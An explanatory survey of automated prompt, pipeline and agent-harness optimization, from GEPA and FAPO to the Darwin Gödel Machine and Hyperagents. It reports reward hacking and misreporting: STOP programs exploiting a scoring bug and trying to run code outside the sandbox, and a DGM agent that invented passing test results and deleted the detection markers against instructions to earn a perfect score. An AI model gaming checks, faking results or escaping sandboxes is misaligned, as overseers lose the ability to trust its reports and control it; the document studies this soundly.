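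GEPA can also merge two candidates. If one descendant of the original billing assistant has a better sorting prompt and another has a better reply prompt, GEPA can build a third assistant with both prompts, without calling the proposer. It does this only if neither parent scores worse than their common ancestor, and at most five times in a run. Merging raised the average score over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 mini, but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the merges came at the wrong time in the Qwen runs.

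### Selection from the Pareto front

An optimizer that always revises its best candidate tends to use its budget on small variations of one early idea. GEPA instead tracks which candidate did best on each question. Suppose the pool holds three versions of the billing assistant, each with invented scores out of 100 on three selection questions.

| Version | Wrong charge | Refund request | Dead router | Average | Chance of becoming the next parent |
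|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 55 | 75 | 2/3 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 100 | 60 | 1/3 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 0 |

A leads on two questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A as the next parent two times out of three and B one time out of three. B has the worst average, but its prompts contain something about routers that A's lack. A rewrite of B could keep the part about routers and improve on the other questions, or GEPA could merge B with A. GEPA does not pick C, even though its average is higher than B's, because C does not lead on any question.

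The usual definition of a Pareto front would include C, since no other version does at least as well on all three questions. GEPA uses a narrower rule. It keeps only candidates with the top score on at least one question, then removes any candidate if another does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. At the end of the search, GEPA returns the version with the best average, which here is A.

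Agrawal and colleagues compared the Pareto rule with two simpler ones on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B and leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. The average score was 48.8 with the starting prompts, 54.9 when GEPA always revised the best candidate, 54.0 with a beam search like ProTeGi's, and 61.3 with the Pareto rule.

### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

The usual alternative to a prompt search is to train the model on the task by reinforcement learning, which changes its weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times, 12 in this experiment, and compares the scores. Answer $i$, with score $r_i$, gets the advantage

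$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. GRPO learns from the score alone and makes no use of written comments.

Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods with Qwen3 8B on six tasks: HotpotQA, HoVer, IFBench (following exact rules for an answer's form), PUPA (using an untrusted outside model without leaking personal details to it) and two sets of math problems. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

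| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average is six percentage points higher than GRPO's, which the paper's summary reports as "6%". The summary also reports that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt, leaving out the almost 3,000 it used afterward as it kept searching. Counting whole searches, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. IFBench is also not an ideal basis for the 35-fold figure, because GRPO left the model slightly worse there and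 GEPA improved it by less than two points.

More than 90 percent of GEPA's total lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks the lead averages less than one point, and GRPO scores higher on AIME. HotpotQA and HoVer are the two tasks where the evaluator's comments name the missing documents, and GRPO did not receive that information. Agrawal and colleagues would say that this is an intended advantage, since a method that reads text can use information that a single score leaves out. But it means the experiment cannot show how much of the lead comes from changing prompts instead of weights and how much from having more information.

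GRPO might also have done better under other conditions. In the main comparison it trained only a small set of added weights, using a method called LoRA that uses fewer computing resources than full training. Agrawal and colleagues tested full training only on a shortened version of HoVer, where they found a similar gap. They also note that recent projects have given GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The result is good evidence that a prompt search can beat training when rollouts are scarce and the evaluator returns an explanation of what went wrong, but weak evidence about what happens with a large budget or a much bigger model.

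Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), including GEPA's lead author, state in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that prompt optimization alone typically cannot match the gains from updating weights. They combine the two in a training run, with a round of GEPA before every six weight updates so that the prompts suit the changing model. They fitted curves to the scores to estimate where each method would level off. For reinforcement learning alone, the estimates were 43.0 percent at predicting the output of code and 17.3 on a hard version of HoVer. For the combination, they were 47.4 and 25.0. The combination also matched the best score of reinforcement learning in as little as a third of the training steps, and it changed the model's behavior less.

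GEPA also works on commercial models. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average score over the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total cost of $86. TextGrad reached 59.1 and a newer version of MIPRO reached 58.7, with similar numbers of rollouts. GEPA beat MIPRO even though it changed only the instructions, while MIPRO optimized both instructions and examples. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to better models, which follow long instructions more reliably than those of 2024.

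Newer models do not always benefit. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA on Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. On a set of competition math problems, accuracy rose from 82.8 to 90.4 percent with Qwen and from 85.2 to 90.8 percent with DeepSeek. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, and with Qwen, GEPA returned the prompt it had started from. Their version of HotpotQA supplied the relevant paragraphs with each question, so there were no searches for GEPA to improve, and the result is only weak evidence about whole pipelines.

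Other researchers have worked on the search itself. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) describes a version that generates several proposals in parallel and finishes three to four times faster. The variants in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) run 20 candidates on the full set of selection questions, compared with 30 for GEPA, and outperform it in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

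Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA on an AI research task, writing the low-level programs (kernels) that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. On a new type of AMD chip, kernels that GPT-4o wrote and revised up to ten times used 4 percent of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. When GEPA searched for better prompts, average use rose to 31 percent. These were early results with a model that is now old, but the prompt search produced faster AI software without any training.

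### FAPO: changing the pipeline as well

GEPA rewrites the prompts but leaves the steps as the developer arranged them. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at Cisco, that can also change the steps. It gives the whole job to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which works in a folder with the pipeline's code and prompts, the training cases, and a list of what it may change.

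After each run, a second agent reads the records of every step and sorts the failures by where they began and whether a new prompt could fix them. Claude Code then proposes one change, and a third agent checks that the change follows the rules, does not leak answers and does not tamper with the scoring. FAPO keeps the change if it raises the score on a separate set of questions, for which Claude Code sees only the total score. FAPO starts with prompts and moves on to settings or new steps only when better prompts stop helping and the failures seem to come from the pipeline's design.

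On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, the second agent found that the model had given a wrong answer in 17 cases, given the right one inside a long sentence in 13, and declined to answer in 8. An instruction to be brief raised accuracy on the selection questions from 39.2 to 65.7 percent, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3. Most of this gain came from putting answers in a form that the metric counted as correct, and the model could probably already answer many of these questions. GEPA's gain of about 30 points with the same model and task probably has much the same cause.

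Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six benchmarks and three models, running every search three times. Both systems started from the same pipelines, and GEPA used Claude Opus 4.6 as its proposer. FAPO won 15 of the 18 comparisons and led by an average of 14.1 points across all 18. Much of that lead reflects FAPO's greater freedom to change the pipelines themselves, as it did in the six comparisons on HoVer and IFBench, where it led by an average of 33.8 points. In the other twelve, it changed only prompts, won nine and led by an average of 4.3 points. GEPA won all three comparisons on AIME, by margins small enough to be due to chance.

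FAPO's changes to the pipelines were fairly simple. For HoVer, it added one or two more rounds of searching. For IFBench, it added ordinary code to enforce the rules about an answer's form, which language models do unreliably but a few lines of code can often do perfectly. With GPT-4.1 mini, this raised the IFBench score to 93.7, compared with 54.8 for GEPA. With the small open model Gemma 3-12B, FAPO's IFBench scores averaged 62.3 with a standard deviation of 28.8. They varied this much because some runs redesigned the pipeline and others only edited prompts.

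### Optimizers in commercial products

Companies already offer these optimizers to their customers. Microsoft has built an Agent Optimizer into its Foundry Agent Service, according to QCon AI's *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026), the summary of a talk that Microsoft's Victor Dibia is due to give in mid-December. Agrawal and colleagues note that Meta includes the newer version of MIPRO in llama-prompt-ops, a free tool for adapting prompts to its Llama models.

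Developers who don't want to use a product can write a basic prompt-optimization loop themselves with little code. In *We Rebuilt a Research Paper's Self-Tuning Loop in 110 Lines*, Churchill (2026) reproduced the prompt-editing part of FAPO for a small firm. The only test used six yes-or-no questions and a deliberately bad starting prompt, so it doesn't show how well the loop performs on hard tasks.

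Dibia writes that most of the money in an optimization run is spent on evaluating candidates rather than on the optimizer itself, and that whether a team adopts the technique depends more on how easily it can create good tests and how long it waits for results than on how sophisticated the algorithm is. Dibia also recommends testing candidates where they cannot affect anything real, having a person review them, and releasing the winners in stages.

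## 2023 to 2025: searching for agent designs written as code

Most of the optimizers described so far rewrite prompts and leave the sequence of steps to a developer. FAPO, from 2026, can also add steps, but researchers had been searching over whole agent designs since 2023. They observed that an agent, apart from its model, is a program. A language model that writes good code can therefore write new agents, including their prompts, loops, checks, tools and memory.

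### STOP: an improver that works on itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that they call an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts a model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

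Here $L$ is the language model, $I_{t-1}$ is the current improver, and $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by the quality of the solutions it finds for ordinary programming tasks.

In the main test task, a program had to work out a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples that included some errors. The average score rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 sometimes made changes that damaged the improver's own code. Mixtral's scores fell more gradually, partly because its changes were small and mostly harmless, such as better documentation. Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of GPT-4's better improvers on five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. The gain ranged from under two points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a logic problem, where the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent.

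Some of the generated programs exploited weaknesses in the experiment. One returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, so the scoring code computed an accuracy of over 1000 percent. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvements, about 0.4 percent of GPT-4's programs tried to run code outside the sandbox, and a written warning did not reduce the rate. Zelikman and colleagues do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changes.

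### Meta Agent Search

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) searched for agent designs written as code. They use the word "agent" broadly, and most of their designs are closer to pipelines.

Their method, Meta Agent Search, gives the proposer a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles model calls and prompt formatting. The proposer only writes one function, "forward", which receives a task and returns an answer. For the phone company, one version might call the model five times on the same billing question and return the most common answer. Another might have one call draft a reply, a second criticize it and a third revise it. Python can express any computation, so in principle the search could find any design.

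Each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads the archive, which holds the code and score of every design so far. The archive starts with well-known designs written by people, such as step-by-step reasoning, majority voting and a debate between several model calls.
2. It describes an "interestingly new" design, names it and writes the forward function.
3. It reviews its own work twice. The first review checks whether the design really differs from those in the archive and looks for bugs and possible improvements. The second checks the code against a list of common mistakes.
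4. The optimizer runs the design on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the proposer gets the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
5. The design enters the archive with its score, whether good or bad.

Hu and colleagues ran 30 rounds on each of four benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the proposer and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the target model. The table compares the results, in percent, with the best of seven hand-written designs and with a prompt from OPRO, which shows the proposer past prompts and their scores.

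| Benchmark | Best hand-written design | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Math in several languages (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in reading and math are large. Those in the last two rows could be due to chance, because each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer more of those questions, which a better design cannot fix.

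They also tested the method on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. The best design the method found, which used feedback from several simulated experts, solved 13.7 percent of the puzzles, compared with 8.0 percent for the best hand-written one. Hu and colleagues trace the use of expert feedback to three earlier designs in the archive, from rounds 5, 11 and 12. They see these as stepping stones, ideas that did not score well at first but proved useful in combination. However, they picked their top three ARC designs by score on the test puzzles, so luck probably inflates the 13.7 percent.

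Some designs also worked on tasks and models outside the search. The best math design scored 69.5 percent on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, compared with 43.6 percent for the best hand-written design. Another math design scored 71.9 on reading comprehension, higher than any hand-written design, but none of the math designs helped on science. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-3.5, one ARC design solved 48.3 percent of the puzzles, compared with 39.3 percent for the best hand-written design.

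The gain on GSM8K looks less impressive compared with other work. In this framework, GPT-3.5 with plain step-by-step reasoning solved only 34.9 percent of the problems, while in the TextGrad experiments it solved 81.1 percent with a single optimized prompt. The framework requires the model to put every reply into a strict data format, which may have hurt the simple designs. If so, the elaborate designs were partly making up for a problem that the framework had created.

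Like prompt optimization, such a search needs only access to a model over the internet, as Hu and colleagues note.

### AFlow: a tree in place of a list

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AFlow* that a proposer reading the whole archive loses track of what worked as the archive grows each round. Their optimizer arranges designs in a tree, where each node is a complete pipeline (they call it a workflow) and each branch is a single change. It explores the tree with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go.

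A round begins with the choice of a pipeline to change. The candidates are the best few so far and the blank template from which the search began. Candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, has the probability

$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{max})}}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates, $s_{max}$ is the highest score, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favors high scores. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, a fifth of the probability is spread evenly, so the search can always return to a weaker candidate or start over.

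The proposer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then receives the chosen pipeline, the earlier changes to it and whether each one helped. It makes one new change, such as adding a step or rewording a prompt. AFlow runs the new pipeline five times on the validation questions and records the outcome with the pipeline it came from, so that the proposer will not repeat a failed change. The researchers also supply ready-made building blocks, such as one that reviews and revises an answer and one that writes and runs tests.

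On six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, AFlow's pipelines averaged 80.3 percent after 20 rounds. The best hand-written method averaged 76.0, and a single plain call to the model averaged 72.8. Meta Agent Search's elaborate designs averaged only 67.2, worse than the plain call. They did especially badly on a set of short programming tasks, scoring 53.4 percent compared with 71.8 for the plain call. These results call for some caution because Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival's method against their own, but later independent work also found weaknesses in Meta Agent Search.

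AFlow's pipelines still worked on other models, but less well. On a programming benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 94.7 percent with the pipeline found for it and 90.8 percent with one found for DeepSeek-V2.5. The best hand-written methods scored 91.6 percent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In both of these searches, the same proposer writes the agents in every round, and those agents never become the proposer. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed the division between proposer and agent by having a coding agent edit its own code. A better coding agent should also be better at editing itself, so gains could build on each other.

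The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. The DGM instead tests each change on a coding benchmark and keeps an archive of the variants, much as many lineages coexist in evolution.

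The first agent in the archive was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, DGM picks a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the agent, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent then makes that change in a copy of its own code, which becomes its child. DGM tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on up to 200 in total if it does very well. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

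An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of its working children. For example, an agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 percent but has no children gets 0.12, so DGM is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. The ancestors of the best agent include two that scored below their own parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A search that always built on the leader would have abandoned that line.

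After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The Polyglot agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, but Claude still edited their code.

Many of the changes gave the agent features that human engineers already build into their own agents. It could now view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. It could also reject a fix that was empty or changed only the tests, and try again. The best open-source agent that people had built on the same model solved 51.0 percent of the same SWE-bench tasks. DGM started from a deliberately basic agent and came close to that score but did not pass it.

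The SWE-bench score comes from tasks that DGM used in the search, so selection probably inflates it somewhat. On Polyglot, the winner scored 38.0 percent on the 50 search tasks but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The cleanest test is to run an agent on a benchmark that was not used to select it. The SWE-bench winner scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot winner's gain on SWE-bench was much smaller, from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

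Results with other models were also mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5 percent with the evolved code. But the code that evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two Claude models by only a little over one point each.

### What self-modification and the archive each add

Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM with one part removed or changed at a time. The table gives the best agent's score, in percent, on the tasks used in the search.

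| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive: always edits the latest version | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

Without an archive, the search hardly improved the agent, because one bad edit weakened the agent that had to make the next one. Removing self-modification did less damage. An unchanging agent that edited copies of itself still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, although its progress slowed early. Self-modification therefore accounts for at most about a third of the gain, and possibly less, because the full run cost about $22,000 and each of these two reduced versions about $10,000, so some of the difference may come from the extra spending. Three runs of the full system on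 Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7 percent and a standard deviation of 2.3.

DGM cannot edit the rules that manage the archive and choose parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these rules fixed to save computing power. They left for future work the larger step of letting agents rewrite the code used to train their own model. Other researchers soon developed the idea further. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the success of all of an agent's descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that modifies them. Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, also from 2026, belong to the same line of work.

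### A perfect score without a fix

Zhang and colleagues report a clear case of a benchmark score rising without any real improvement. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes invented tool results, writing that it had run the tests and they had all passed when it had run nothing. The researchers had DGM try to fix this in a separate run of 150 rounds.

To detect the invented results, they had the agent's code add special markers to the record of every real tool call. If the model's own text contained a marker, the model was imitating a tool call instead of making one. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding this and up to one more for using its tools.

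One agent earned the full two points after two modifications. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the detector found nothing. Another agent scored 1.67 without such a workaround. The agents could not see the scoring code in these trials, and gaming was more common in trials where they could.

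In the main SWE-bench runs, o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. It could have leaked answers, but the researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. Good results with other models and on other benchmarks also make it unlikely that leaked answers explain the gains.

### Does it help to read past designs?

In October 2025, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested the assumption behind Meta Agent Search that the proposer learns from the archive. They closely followed the original setup, with GPT-4o as the proposer, GPT-3.5 as the target model, seven starting designs and 30 rounds, but varied what the proposer could read. In one version it read every past design, as in the original. In another it read only the seven starting designs, so each new design was a fresh attempt. In the last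 it read the seven best designs so far. El and colleagues chose the winner of each search on the training questions and then tested it on new ones. These are the average test scores over three runs, in percent:

| Benchmark | Best starting design | Reads all past designs | Reads only the starting designs | Reads the best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
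| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The proposer did worse when it read all its earlier designs than when it ignored them. Most of the difference comes from math, where the original method gained only about three points over the best starting design, compared with 14 in the paper by Hu and colleagues. Reading only the best designs worked better than reading them all, but El and colleagues found no clear advantage over fresh attempts on the test questions. Each version was run three times, so the small differences in the table mean little.

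These results weaken the stepping-stone account of Meta Agent Search, in which later designs build on earlier ones in the archive. An idea from round 5 may well reappear in a later design, but the search did not necessarily need the archive to find it. A model that already knows the prompting literature can come up with much the same ideas in thirty independent attempts.

They count less strongly against DGM, because its proposer edits the working code of one agent from the archive rather than reading through a list of past agents. Each new agent therefore starts with every improvement its parent had inherited. Starting from scratch would throw those improvements away, and a coding agent has many more parts worth keeping than a short function that answers exam questions.

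### Thirty designs, similar mistakes

A search produces dozens of agents, and a developer normally uses one. If the others succeeded on different questions, a program could send each question to the agent most likely to get it right. El and colleagues checked for this by comparing which training questions each pair of agents answered correctly. For agents that are simply right or wrong on each question, their measure is

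$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{questions both got right}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the numbers of questions the two agents got right. Two agents that each solve 60 of 100 questions, with 50 in common, have a similarity of 0.83.

The agents were often very similar, especially when the proposer read only the best designs, since it then produced variations on a few successful ideas. Similarity was lowest when it read all past designs, but this is partly an artifact, because an agent that fails most questions shares few successes with the others and so looks original. A second measure, which also counts shared failures, showed much the same pattern.

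For 95.9 percent of the training questions, at least one of the 90 designs from fresh attempts across three runs got the right answer. This figure overstates the potential of combining agents, because two of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. On those, nearly every question would also get at least one right answer from 90 agents guessing at random.

### When a search pays for itself

A search has a fixed cost, and the agent it finds is often more expensive to run than a simple one because it makes more model calls. El and colleagues therefore compared designs by their cost per correct answer. Suppose the search costs $C_0$, the new agent costs $c_d$ per question and is right a share $a_d$ of the time, and the hand-written agent costs $c_h$ and is right a share $a_h$ of the time. The two have the same cost per correct answer after

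$$n = \frac{C_0}{\dfrac{a_d}{a_h}\,c_h - c_d}$$

questions. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself.

Suppose the phone company's hand-written assistant costs 1 cent per question and gets 60 percent right. A $60 search finds one that costs 1.1 cents and gets 75 percent right. Each correct answer now costs less, and the company recovers the $60 after 40,000 questions. If the new assistant cost 1.3 cents per question, each correct answer would cost more than before, and the company would never recover the $60.

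In the experiments, the search broke even only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions, and only when the proposer ignored its past designs. The version that read the whole archive was the most expensive, because its input grew every round and its agents cost the most to run.

This calculation assumes a wrong answer costs nothing beyond the model calls. That is reasonable if a program can check each answer and try again, and El and colleagues say their analysis is best suited to such tasks. It is less reasonable for a billing assistant that sends out incorrect refunds. If each mistake costs the phone company a dollar, a 15-point gain in accuracy saves 15 cents per question, and the $60 search pays for itself after about 400 questions.

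The price of a search also varies widely. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for a 20-round AFlow search. DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost $22,000, or 500 times as much, mostly because each trial of an agent on 60 tasks cost around $350. At that rate, $22,000 would pay for running the agent on about 3,800 tasks. Few individual developers could justify that expense, but a company's coding agent that serves thousands of programmers could run on that many tasks in a day.

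## 2026: agents that rewrite their own harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine let an agent edit its own code, but a second model decided on each change after reading the record of one failed task. In 2026, researchers began to give the whole job to general coding agents, the products that programmers use to write software. Such an agent can search thousands of files from old runs, work out what went wrong, edit any part of a harness and test the result. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) think this became practical only after coding agents improved greatly around early 2026. Many others soon took up the idea. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (November 2026) cites at least ten papers on self-improving agents from August to October.

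### Meta-Harness: the search history as a folder

Earlier optimizers gave the proposer a short summary of past attempts, such as OPRO's list of prompts and scores. Lee and colleagues estimate that these methods supplied 100 to 30,000 tokens per step. Testing one harness on long tasks can produce 10 million tokens of logs, far more than a model can read at once.

Meta-Harness keeps all of it in a folder, which holds the code, the scores and the full run records of every harness tried so far. A round goes as follows:

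1. Claude Code, the proposer, searches the folder with ordinary text-search commands and opens the files that look useful. In the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 files per round.
2. It works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes a few new ones as Python programs.
3. The optimizer checks that each program runs, scores it on the search tasks and adds the results to the folder.

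Claude Code chooses which earlier harness to build on, if any. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

Most of the gain came from letting the proposer read the raw records. On text classification, the median harness scored 34.6 percent on the search tasks when the proposer saw only code and scores, 34.9 when it also got written summaries, and 50.0 when it could read the records. In the search on command-line tasks, Claude Code's first attempts combined code fixes with a rewritten prompt and did worse than the original. It identified the rewritten prompt, which those attempts shared, as the likely cause and tested the fixes without it. It found its best harness later, by adding to the existing parts without changing them. This looks more like debugging than the educated guesses that Ma and colleagues found in proposers from 2024.

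Lee and colleagues tested the method in three areas. In the text classification test, a model receives labeled examples one at a time, and the harness controls what is stored and what the model sees later. The new harness averaged 48.6 percent on three datasets, compared with 40.9 percent for the best hand-designed one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input. The gain came from predicting criminal charges and diagnosing diseases, while the score on a chemistry dataset fell by two points. On nine datasets not used in the search, the lead was smaller, 73.1 percent to 70.2 percent.

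For mathematics, the harness had to pick useful examples from more than 500,000 solved problems and show them to a model working on an olympiad-level problem. Average accuracy across five models rose from 34.1 to 38.8 percent, although the search for a better harness had used only one of them. However, a standard search tool that fetched five similar problems reached 38.1 percent.

The third test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 hard command-line tasks in areas such as system administration and cybersecurity. The search started from two harnesses, including Terminus-KIRA, which experts had tuned for this benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness raised Terminus-KIRA's score from 74.7 to 76.4 percent, a gain of about one and a half tasks. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 33.7 to 37.6 percent. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, which they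 describe as standard practice on a benchmark where many teams compete. They checked the code for leaked answers, but the small gain with Opus could still be luck.

### Self-Harness: one model as worker and engineer

In Meta-Harness, the proposer is often a stronger model than the one it helps. Self-Harness, a June 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, has the same model perform the tasks and edit the harness. They argue that each model makes different recurring mistakes, so without this self-editing, engineers would have to retune the harness for every new model. The most capable models also have no stronger model to act as proposer.

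The first stage is weakness mining. The agent attempts the held-in tasks, and the benchmark's own tests decide whether it passed. The system then analyzes each failed run $r$ and gives it a signature

$$\phi(r) = (c, q, m)$$

where $c$ is the reason the tests rejected the result, $q$ is how the agent's behavior contributed to that, and $m$ is the general habit behind it. For example, two runs might both fail because a required file is missing. One agent may have spent all its time exploring, while the other wrote the file and then deleted it after an error. The system groups failures only if all three parts match, because the members of a group should need the same fix. Large groups that look fixable go to the top of the list.

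In the proposal stage, the model receives these groups along with the editable parts of the harness, examples of behavior that already works, and a summary of earlier attempts. It writes several small edits and notes what each might break. It is not supposed to propose edits for a failure if the task was too hard for the model.

The last stage is a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. An edit may not lower the score on either the held-in or the held-out tasks, so one that gained five held-in successes but lost one held-out success would fail. If several compatible edits pass, the system merges them.

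Zhang and colleagues ran Self-Harness on 64 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, with two attempts at each. The table gives pass rates in percent. The last column converts the held-out rates into counts of successful attempts, assuming 21 held-out tasks, a number that fits all the reported figures.

| Model | Held-in | Held-out | Held-out successes, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 17 → 26 |
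| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 10 → 16 |
| GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 18 → 24 |

The held-out gains are six to nine extra successes, and the acceptance rule had already rejected edits that lowered the held-out score. This helps explain why all three models improved on all three benchmarks. The sizes of the gains are more informative. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out chores across several apps, GLM-5's held-out rate rose from 41.1 to 77.8 percent, far too much to be luck. On a set of real software bugs, it rose from 48.5 to 50.0 percent, which is one extra success.

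The accepted edits were modest. MiniMax's original harness included an instruction to begin by finding the smallest relevant thing to edit. One edit added an instruction to identify the file the task requires and write a first version as early as possible. Another switched on a counter, so that after 50 tool messages the harness sends the agent a warning that it seems to be stuck, with instructions to sum up its evidence, take the smallest remaining step and run one check. On a task to count the tokens in part of a dataset, MiniMax had explored the data at length without ever writing down an answer. With the new harness, it found the right part, counted the tokens, saved the answer and read the file back.

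In one task, Qwen wrote the required script, ran into errors while editing it, deleted it and stopped. Its new harness responds to a tool error with an instruction to find and create the missing file immediately. GLM-5's edits included a reminder to make newly installed tools available to later commands.

### Hyperagents: editing the method of improvement

In Self-Harness, a model can edit its harness, but the three stages stay as people wrote them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change the method of improvement as well. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has a fixed procedure for choosing changes. That procedure suited coding agents because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, whereas getting better at reviewing scientific papers does not improve an agent's ability to edit itself.

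A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. One performs the task, and the other rewrites the program, including itself. On the Polyglot programming exercises, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. At predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, their accuracy rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a hand-built reviewer. The first agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the early gain came from fixing this. When they froze the part that does the rewriting, the median run still scored zero after 100 rounds. But a Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 59 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' 71 percent.

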